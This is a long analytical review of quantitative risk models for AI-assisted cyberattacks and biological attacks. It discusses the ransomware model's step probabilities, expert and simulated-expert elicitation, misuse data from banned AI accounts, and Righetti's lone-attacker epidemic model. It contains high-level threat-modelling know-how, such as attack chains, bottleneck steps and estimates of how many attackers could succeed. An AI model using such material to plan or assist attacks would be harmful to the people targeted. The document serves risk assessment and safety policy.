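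The group feedback had made this error worse. One simulated expert on the Claude panel had read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after being told it was unusually high. The same could easily happen in a human Delphi study when participants see each other's estimates but not the misunderstanding behind them. The IDEA protocol's open discussion is a sensible precaution, provided participants discuss what the question means before they compare answers.

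Other tests have been less favourable. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compares several language models with six human security experts on a survey. The humans disagreed widely, the models rarely agreed with each other, and the measured similarity between models and humans was zero in most cases. Briefing may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Lorenz and Fritz, who supplied baselines and detailed evidence rather than just survey questions.

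The stated ranges in several of these studies were too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that far fewer than 95% of the LLMs' 95% ranges for population statistics contained the true value. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time. Researchers can widen such ranges based on how often earlier ones missed the true value, but this requires questions with known answers, and attack models have hardly any.

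### The eight scenarios without a human panel

The estimates for the other eight scenarios rest on one language model and one human reviewer. The success probabilities are probably the most reliable of these estimates, although the comparison with humans covers only one type of attacker and one type of target. The estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per attack are much less reliable. If each were 30% lower than a human panel's, their product would be about a third of the panel's, and if each were 70% lower, it would be less than 3%.

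The gap in the ransomware study is a weak basis for correcting the estimates for the eight scenarios upward, because the human experts' estimates may have been too high, as most forecasters' were in the laboratory trial. The gap could also be quite different for amateurs who send phishing emails or for state spies.

Narrow ranges can also lower a mean even when the best guess rises. In the earlier example, the baseline curve for the number of attackers ran from 10 to 110, with a peak at 30 and a mean of 40. If the simulated expert estimates that AI will add a few attackers and gives a curve from 20 to 44 with a peak at 32, the mean falls to 32, so AI reduces the number of attackers by 20% in the model. Murray and colleagues think this effect helps explain why two of their scenarios showed less risk with 2025 AI than without AI. They advise against using the numbers directly for decisions,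 and they are clearly right about these eight scenarios.

### What experts fail to notice

How the modeller draws the tree can also distort experts' estimates. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, including a branch for "all other problems", and asked how often each branch would be the cause. Participants who saw a version with several major branches missing should have moved the missing share to "all other problems", but they raised it far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake as students. People also gave a cause a larger total share when the tree split it into two branches.

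This is a serious problem for attack models. An expert who estimates the chance of getting into a network "by any method" should include routes the modeller forgot, but the experiment suggests that experts who have just studied a diagram of two routes will mostly think about those two. Asking them afterwards whether anything is missing is unlikely to be enough.

Murray and colleagues had a similar worry about their baselines, since each reviewer saw a finished model and may have stayed too close to its numbers. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them. This takes more work, but it would deal with both problems, because experts who build their own models can't be anchored by someone else's. Some biases would remain, such as a reluctance to give extreme probabilities.

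### Asking for the total risk directly

Splitting a question into parts is only worthwhile if it gives a better answer than asking the question whole. Fabien, commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* on the online forum LessWrong, argued that it probably doesn't. Fabien would instead describe an AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them how much annual damage to expect. The experts can then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as the possibility that attacks multiply once they become profitable or that defenders spend more once losses grow.

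Krys, one of the researchers behind the cyber models, replied that experts in the workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. Krys also cited a standard textbook on elicitation, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved the estimates. Krys accepted that the studies are old and may not apply to this type of model, and that the gain might disappear when the modeller combines the parts.

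Whether multiplying separate estimates is more accurate than guessing the result directly depends on how the errors are related. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6, which could easily be better than a direct guess. If all ten errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 58. Experts who generally overestimate or underestimate AI would make errors that go in the same direction.

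Krys also argued that narrow questions make it easier for experts to agree. Fabien replied convincingly that if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modeller joined the parts. A modeller who reports only their agreement on the parts hides that uncertainty. Krys replied that experts who disagree about a total may simply be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help separate this from real disagreement. That is a fair point, and the ransom question shows that misunderstandings happen even with narrow questions. But it is a reason to describe the scenario carefully, which a modeller can also do when asking about the total.

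The best argument for splitting an attack into steps is that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the total directly. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. The fivefold increase is useful to know, but it doesn't show which step of an attack a safeguard should target. A model that estimates each step separately at least gives an answer, which others can dispute.

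Modellers can use both approaches. The ransomware study asked each expert for 50 estimates, and asking for the total annual harm at each of the five levels of AI capability would have added only five more. If an expert's separate answers implied $20 million a year and the direct answer was $200 million, the group could discuss what the model had left out or what the expert had overlooked. Krys said the team would like to use direct estimates to check its models this way, but had so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

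## Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Security analysts split cyber risk into factors before anyone did the same for AI misuse. Jackson and colleagues call Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) the most mature of these earlier methods. An analyst using FAIR estimates how often attacks happen, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses would be, then combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The nine models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 also trace how particular AI capabilities would change an attack, which FAIR was not designed to do. Each model estimates the annual loss from one kind of attack at three levels of AI capability: the baseline, the best AI of October 2025, and a "saturated" level at which AI reliably solves the hacking tests on which the estimates are based.

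### Attackers, targets and methods

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues classified attackers on the operational capacity (OC) scale that RAND researchers published in 2024, which runs from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For targets, they grouped the sectors on official US and British lists of critical infrastructure. They started the list of methods from seven categories in a Google DeepMind study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). But a category such as phishing covers only one step of an attack, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to write out complete attacks.

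This produced far more combinations than they could model. They kept attacks that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to benefit noticeably from AI, and they dropped near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained:

| Level | Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using purchased passwords; phishing to steal passwords and sell them |
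| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading a company's online services; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | A leading state hacking organisation | Sabotage of a regional electricity company; sabotage of a much larger one |
| OC5 | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

Murray and colleagues left out attacks where they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine are not a fair sample of cyberattacks. Even if AI raises the risk in most of them, it may not raise the risk of most kinds of attack.

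### The steps of the ransomware model

Murray and colleagues publish only one model in full, the small-company ransomware model, which the human panel also assessed. In this model, a group of about ten criminals exploits a flaw in a company's internet-facing software. They copy the company's data, encrypt its systems, and demand payment to restore the systems and keep the data private. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

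Murray and colleagues kept 11 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics. They left out Persistence (keeping access over time) because a fast attacker can do without it, Credential Access because it overlaps with another step, and Defense Evasion for the reason given earlier.

Two of the 11 steps, Reconnaissance and Resource Development (preparing tools), have a 100% chance of success because an attempt in this model begins only once both are complete. AI can still help with these steps, but that benefit has to be counted as more attempts or as a higher chance of success at later steps. Estimates for the later steps have to include any such increase.

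The table gives the most likely value for each step. The baseline values come from industry data and expert review, and the AI-assisted values come from the panel of simulated experts.

| Step | Baseline | October 2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resource Development | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Initial Access (getting in) | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 61% | 60% |
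| Privilege Escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Lateral Movement (spreading to other machines) | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Command and Control (directing the malware) | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Impact (encrypting the systems) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
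| **Product** | **6.4%** | **11%** | **14%** |

Nobody estimated the effect of AI on Discovery, Collection, Command and Control or Exfiltration, because their baselines were already at least 85%. The small changes in those rows must therefore come from fitting curves to the baseline ranges and sampling from them. Together, these changes raise the October 2025 product by about 5%. Most of the increase attributed to AI comes from Execution, Initial Access and Privilege Escalation.

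The baseline values are rough. For Execution, Murray and colleagues noted that about half of companies have advanced monitoring software, that small companies often lack the staff to respond to its alerts, and that attackers can try again if one method fails. They therefore set the baseline at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%.

### From steps to annual loss

To estimate the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger organisation. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This gives 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9 groups, which they rounded to 10, with a stated range of 1 to 40. The calculation treats the three percentages as independent.

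They chose 200 attempts per group per year after making three estimates. Working time would allow about 150, past successes suggested 350, and 400 would bring in ransoms often enough to keep the group motivated.

The figure of 350 attempts depends on what counts as one attacker. Murray and colleagues assume three or four successful attacks per person per year, which roughly matches the court records of two convicted criminals. But they also use figures for the ransomware service LockBit, which had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. If those affiliates were groups of ten, the same reasoning would give about 35 attempts per group instead of 350.

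The expected ransom per successful attack is $165,000, as calculated earlier. Recovery, including lost business and staff time, costs another $650,000. About 80% of the harm is therefore money that the criminals never receive.

| Factor | Baseline | October 2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
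| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Expected harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Annual loss** | **$104 million** | **$258 million** | **$590 million** |

The bottom row multiplies the unrounded most likely values. Murray and colleagues round the baseline harm to $0.8 million and get $102 million.

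The simulation gives quite different totals from the products in the table. With October 2025 AI, the most likely simulated loss is $103 million, and 90% of results fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion. At the saturated level, the most likely loss is $196 million, and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. These most likely losses are lower than the table's products because the distributions for the most uncertain steps extend much further below their peaks than above them, and a few low draws can make the whole product small. For Initial Access, for example, the most likely value is 66%, but 90% of the draws fall between 18% and 93%.

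Murray and colleagues measure AI's effect by dividing the mean simulated loss with AI by the mean baseline loss. Comparing the baseline of $102 million with the simulated $103 million could wrongly suggest that AI made no difference, because the first figure is a product of best guesses and the second is the peak of a skewed distribution.

They also checked whether the baseline was plausible. In the model, each group succeeds about 13 times a year and collects about $2.1 million in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The match is reassuring, but twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total. The check also covers only ransoms, which are the smaller part of the harm.

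### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with October 2025 AI than at the baseline. Losses were higher still at the saturated level. The size of the increase showed no clear relation to the attacker's skill level, so the models don't support a general claim that AI helps amateurs more than experts, or the reverse.

The amateur phishing scenario had the largest uplift at the October 2025 level. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. This is plausible, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence from 2023 suggests that better emails alone may not raise losses much. For sabotage of a large electricity company, the simulated experts thought that AI of the time could help little with sophisticated exploits, but that a system at the saturated level could probably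 help more.

For ransomware against small companies, the human panel expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated panel did at both levels of AI, in some cases more than ten times larger.

Murray and colleagues designed two pairs of scenarios to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. In the ransomware pair, the numbers of attackers and successful attacks increased for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. In the sabotage pair, the number of attackers grew more for the large electricity company, while the number of successful attacks grew more for the small one. Neither result is strong evidence, partly because there is a problem with the ransomware estimates for large companies.

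### Why risk appeared to fall in two scenarios

According to the models, the AI available in October 2025 reduced the risk from ransomware against large companies and from espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts often argued that AI tools would hinder or mislead attackers, and they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which can lower the mean, as explained earlier.

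The first explanation is weak for elite attackers, who can test a tool and stop using it if it doesn't help. The simulated experts acknowledged that such attackers could limit the problem. In the espionage scenario, all four main factors fell, including the number of attackers, but a clumsy tool seems unlikely to make a state disband its hacking teams. Small decreases also compound, so a 10% fall in each of four factors lowers the total by 34%.

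The estimation method is therefore the more likely cause. It probably lowered some estimates in the other seven scenarios too, where larger increases hid the reduction. One remedy would be to ask the panel only for the ratio by which AI changes each factor and then apply that ratio to the whole baseline curve. A panel that saw no effect from AI would answer 1, and the mean would not change.

### Dividing the uplift among the factors

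When several factors multiply, there is no obvious way to divide an increase among them. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and triples their chance of success, so that annual losses rise from $10 million to $60 million. Changing the number of attacks first adds $10 million, and changing the success rate then adds $40 million. In the opposite order, the success rate adds $20 million and the number of attacks adds $30 million.

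Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. They apply them to the logarithm of the risk, because logarithms turn a product into a sum and the order then makes no difference. If B is a factor's baseline mean and U its mean with AI, the factor's share is:

share of factor i = ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ) / (sum of |ln(Uⱼ / Bⱼ)| over all factors j) × 100%

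In the example, doubling the attacks accounts for ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 39% of the increase and tripling the success rate for 61%. The same formula can be applied to the most likely values in the ransomware model with October 2025 AI:

| Factor | Ratio to baseline | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 1.20 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Attempts per group | 1.08 | 0.07 | 8% |
| Probability of success | 1.71 | 0.54 | 59% |
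| Harm per success | 1.12 | 0.12 | 13% |
| **Total** | **2.48** | **0.91** | **100%** |

The shares don't measure the size of the increase. If the number of attackers rises by 25% and the success rate falls by 20%, the risk doesn't change, but the two factors get shares of +50% and −50%. A factor with a large share in one scenario may therefore have changed less than a factor with a small share in another.

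No single factor drives the uplift in all nine scenarios. The number of attackers can be decisive in one model and unimportant in another, as can success and harm. Only the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract the police and need more infrastructure than attackers have. Some human experts had similar doubts about ransomware, while others thought that AI could automate the slowest technical work.

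The human experts also disagreed about newcomers. Some said the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is being accepted by an established organisation, and that AI does little to change this. LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new groups to work on their own.

The newer cyber model that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 holds the harm per successful attack fixed. The small share for harm in the table gives some support to that assumption, at least for attacks on small companies.

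Murray and colleagues then divided the uplift in the probability of success among the steps. They report that Execution, Impact and Initial Access gain most, and their more detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. The pattern is inconsistent, and in some scenarios Initial Access becomes less likely to succeed with AI. The method also favours some steps, because steps with a baseline of 85% or more had no AI-assisted estimates and steps that a scenario leaves out count as zero. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to where AI helps attackers in general.

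### Which level fits AI in 2026?

The October 2025 level is out of date, and it was probably too low even then. For Cybench, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the tasks Anthropic gave it. They took this to mean that it could solve tasks up to the difficulty of one that took the fastest human team 43 minutes. For BountyBench, they used an older OpenAI system because nobody had published results for newer systems.

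Murray and colleagues used an odd method to translate the BountyBench results. They ranked the benchmark's 47 tasks from easiest to hardest and added up the ranks of the five tasks the OpenAI system had solved (3, 5, 29, 35 and 41), which gave 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks. This credits the system with easy tasks it failed and ignores three much harder ones it solved. The harder tasks may well matter more, because a system that sometimes solves them could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

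AI systems have improved quickly since then. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit software flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. Two months later, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The saturated level is therefore probably the better match for the strongest systems of late 2026, although placing them exactly would require their results on each task. The simulated experts had inferred that a system at that level could probably exploit real targets, and Mythos Preview can do so.

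AI systems that solve every task in a benchmark all get the same risk estimate, even if some are much more capable than others. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because AI had not yet mastered them. To track further progress, the risk models need harder benchmarks and new estimates to go with them.

Attackers may not have full access to the strongest AI systems, though the models assume they do, on the grounds that determined users can usually get around safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of gaining access. This factor should multiply only the increase caused by AI. If a quarter of ransomware groups had access to October 2025 AI, the annual loss in the table above would be $104 million plus a quarter of the $154 million increase, or about $143 million. Multiplying the whole $258 million by a quarter would give $65 million, which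 is less than the loss without AI.

### What the models leave out

The benchmarks measure some of the relevant skills poorly. Neither tests social engineering, although the scenario with the largest uplift at the October 2025 level is a phishing attack. For ransom negotiations, Murray and colleagues used Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, and stronger encryption might put more pressure on the victim. They acknowledge the poor fit. Many of the human experts found it hard to use performance on such tasks to estimate the chance that a company pays, which depends heavily on its finances, backups and policies.

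The models assume that defenders don't react. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is reasonable for the first months after a new capability appears, but less so for a forecast of annual losses, since companies can also use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. The models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out the effect of alerting the defenders.

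Some attacks also extend beyond a single scenario. In one of the OC2 scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them, and most of the harm comes later, when the buyers use them. Murray and colleagues had to approximate that second attack. They suggest linking the models so that the output of one becomes the input of another.

Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to model. If amateurs never attack a certain type of industrial plant today, the baseline is zero, so the uplift cannot be expressed as a ratio. The modeller has to estimate the number of attacks directly, with no past attacks to work from.

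The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so adding up their losses would not give a global total. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers but think the results can help set priorities. Even that use needs care, because the estimation method appears to have reversed the direction of change in two scenarios and could easily have changed the order of the others. The ransomware model is more useful as a list of assumptions that specialists can check one by one.

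### Looking for costs instead of probabilities

Google DeepMind's framework starts from the resources an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could let attackers complete resource-intensive steps with few resources. For example, an expert can take months to find an unknown software flaw, so only well-funded groups have been able to carry out some attacks.

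Researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains. They propose to measure how AI changes the cost of these chains over time, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. They used incident records and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks in each chain, which Murray and colleagues define in their methodology paper as steps that need at least 10% of the attack's resources. Tests of an AI system then concentrate on those steps.

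Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $6,000 to develop an exploit. If AI cuts the cost of developing the exploit by 90%, the attack costs $4,600, and a group with $100,000 can afford 21 attacks instead of 10. If AI instead eliminates the cost of a $500 step, the attack costs $9,500, and the group can still afford only 10. It therefore makes sense to test AI's effect on the expensive steps first.

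A cheap step can still stop most attackers. If a step costs almost nothing but fails 95% of the time, analysts can identify it as a bottleneck with a probability model but will miss it if they look only at cost. Murray and colleagues argue that likelihood can identify bottlenecks just as well as cost and may apply to more kinds of risk. The two measures are most useful together, because cost mainly affects how many attacks a group can attempt and probability determines how many of those succeed.

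Some AI companies have written cost or time into their cyber thresholds. Jackson and colleagues report that the company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, and that an early OpenAI framework used a doubling of productivity on key tasks. Such thresholds are easier to test than those that use words like "meaningful", but a tenfold reduction in the cost of a rare attack may matter less than a 20% reduction in the cost of a common one.

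Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on their 50 challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale. That result dates from March 2025 and is weak evidence about current systems. Their criticism of other tests remains more relevant. They found that evaluators focused on exploiting software flaws and paid much less attention to reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a network.

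### What attackers have used AI for

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to the ATT&CK framework and found examples of all 14 tactics the framework then included.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware and other capabilities | 69% |
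| Privilege escalation | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and far fewer used it inside a victim's network. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues fixed Resource Development, which includes developing malware, at 100% and left out Defense Evasion. The two most common uses of AI, developing malware and evading defenses, therefore affect the estimated risk only if the panel included them in other factors.

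The shares measure how often attackers asked for help, not how much the help contributed to their attacks. Criminals might use AI constantly for malware they could have written anyway, and rarely for a later step where it is decisive. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail, so it omits attackers who were careful enough to avoid detection or who used other companies' models.

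Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added these instead of multiplying them, so that someone who builds working malware gets a high score even if there is no known victim. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and can't replace an estimate of expected harm.

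Using AI for lateral movement was the strongest sign of high risk among the techniques. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method may account for part of this link, because using AI inside a victim's network is likely to raise the contribution and impact scores. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more low- and medium-skilled attackers using AI in live operations.

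The state-sponsored spying campaign of November 2025 is hard to represent in any model built from separate steps. The group behind it received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. It differed from them because it had built software around Claude that let the AI carry out one step after another and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no category for this. In the models by Murray and colleagues, it could appear as a higher chance of success at every step or as more attempts per attacker, the only factor that was never the main source of uplift in their nine scenarios.

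## Models of AI-assisted biological attacks

Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never succeeded, so modellers have much less data to check their estimates against than modellers of cyberattacks, who can compare some of theirs with breach reports and ransom payments. Attempts to model biological attacks nonetheless predate current AI. The US government used event trees in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, though the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees alone were insufficient.

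### Chain length and the number of attackers

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used an attack chain to work out whether a biological event is more likely to come from the few people with the skill and money to carry out an attack or the many with a little of both. In their model, each actor has a level of "power", and the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed among actors by a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. For an actor of a given power, success at one step is independent of success at the others.

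If N actors each make one attempt and pass each of n steps with probability p, the expected number of successes is N × pⁿ. Suppose there are 10 strong actors who pass each step 90% of the time and 10,000 weak ones who pass each step 30% of the time:

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, strong actors | Expected successes, weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 5% |
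| 7 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 24 | 80% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 270 | 97% |

Weak actors are 1,000 times as numerous as strong actors, but strong actors are three times as likely to pass each step, so they are 3ⁿ times as likely to complete an attack with n steps. The two groups pose equal risk when 3ⁿ = 1,000, or n ≈ 6.3. This matches the pattern Sandberg and Nelson found, in which the likely perpetrator of an event is a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become the main source of risk as the number of steps falls.

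In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. They judge that ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier, and argue that this effectively shortens the chain. They are replying to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, 2024), which they read as claiming that such a tool adds real risk only if it can affect the chain on its own.

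Qureshi and colleagues are right that partial help with several steps can matter. If AI raised the weak actors' chance from 0.3 to 0.45 at four of the seven steps in the example, their expected successes would rise from 2.2 to 11, more than twice the strong actors' 4.8. Removing one step entirely would multiply the weak actors' successes by 3.3, so the fivefold increase from making four steps easier is equivalent to removing only about 1.3 steps. Qureshi and colleagues judged whether ESM3 could plausibly help with each step but not by how much, so their analysis can't show which group would then pose more risk.

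### Six factors for lone attackers

Sandberg and Nelson's result concerns who would be responsible if an event happened. To estimate how often one would happen, a modeller also needs to know how many people would try. Righetti includes this in a model of "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The outcome is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six factors:

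expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given education and enough money to make an attempt.
- L is the share of them who could synthesise a virus in a working laboratory without interference.
- O is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory.
- R is the chance that such a person actually tries in a given year.
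- E is the chance that a release causes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups. The AI scenario assumes a system that, in a laboratory trial, enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise an influenza virus within three months. It also assumes that the system helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

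| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| L, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| O, both cases | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, baseline, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| R, with AI, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for every group, with or without AI.

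Righetti keeps O the same even when the AI also helps with planning, because he assumes that the lower ability of the people who complete the laboratory work with AI roughly cancels this help. At the baseline, graduates who manage the laboratory work are unusually capable, so they would also do better than most at the practical obstacles. With AI, more ordinary people get through the laboratory work. It is reasonable to assume that the two effects work in opposite directions, but nothing shows that they are the same size.

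The quality of the evidence varies a lot between factors. Education statistics give a fairly good estimate of A, and historical epidemics give one of D. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about L. Some thought even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed using online resources. L also depends on persistence. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the time required doubles, and forecasters expected 63% of successes among graduates to come from people who keep trying for at least a year. To raise L much, an AI system would therefore have to help the larger number of people who would otherwise give up within months.

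R is the weakest estimate. Past cases involving biological agents suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year, and a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests about 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03 for graduates, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. For E, Righetti multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads, then rounded the result up from 16% to 20%.

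### Recalculating the result

Righetti's summary tables mislabel O as the percentage who "would still be caught" or stopped. O is the success rate, because the formula needs success rates and a more detailed table gives almost the same numbers as success rates. The number of people able to carry out an attack confirms this. The simulation's median is 89,000, and multiplying A, L and O gives 124,000 if O is the success rate but 306,000 if it is the failure rate. The yearly chance of an epidemic doesn't reveal the error, because it is 0.16% under one reading and 0.18% under the other.

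With O as the success rate, each group contributes the following to the yearly chance of an epidemic:

| Group | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Other people | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| **Total** | **0.16%** | **1.14%** |
| Righetti's simulated median | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, although they are less than 0.1% of the people in the model. With AI, their share of the risk falls to about a fifth. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this shift towards less skilled attackers when steps become easier.

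Almost half of the increase comes from R, because Righetti assumes that graduates and other people would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI had improved their chances. If R stayed the same, the total with AI would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%. The assumption is plausible, but no laboratory trial could test it.

The value of O for novices also affects the total with AI more than it affects the baseline. The tables give 26% or 33%, but Righetti's text gives 50%. Using 50% would raise the baseline only from 0.16% to 0.20%, because most of the baseline risk comes from PhDs, but it would raise the total with AI from 1.14% to almost 2%.

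Multiplying the printed values, a 0.15% chance and 2.5 million deaths, gives 3,750 expected deaths per year, but Righetti reports 2,000. The figures differ because 2.5 million is close to the mean of D, while 2,000 is the median of the simulated results. Righetti's 90% range for D runs from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Using the median for D gives 1,500 deaths per year, which is closer to 2,000.

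Righetti's central estimates for the groups also don't add up to the estimate for the total. The yearly chance of an attack is 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for other people, which sums to 0.5%, but the simulation gives 1% for all groups together. When distributions have long upper tails, at least one group's value is often far above its median, so the median of the total can be well above the sum of the medians.

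Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 per year, but both figures are medians over the uncertainty in the inputs, whereas expected harm is a mean. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, as their ranges suggest, the means are about four times higher, at around 8,000 and 58,000. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths per year instead of 12,000. The means depend heavily on extreme cases that nobody can check, but using medians doesn't solve that problem for a government deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

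### Ranges and reviewers

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, with AI | Reviewers, baseline | Reviewers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
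| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's estimate of a sevenfold uplift from AI is less uncertain than the totals with and without AI, because most of the uncertainty comes from factors that affect both totals in the same way. If attackers are ten times as common as Righetti thinks, both totals are ten times too low and the ratio between them is unchanged. The large overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't mean that the effect of AI could easily be zero. The uplift still depends on the assumed changes in L and R.

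The similar medians are weaker support than they look because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards Righetti's. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same factor that did not overlap.

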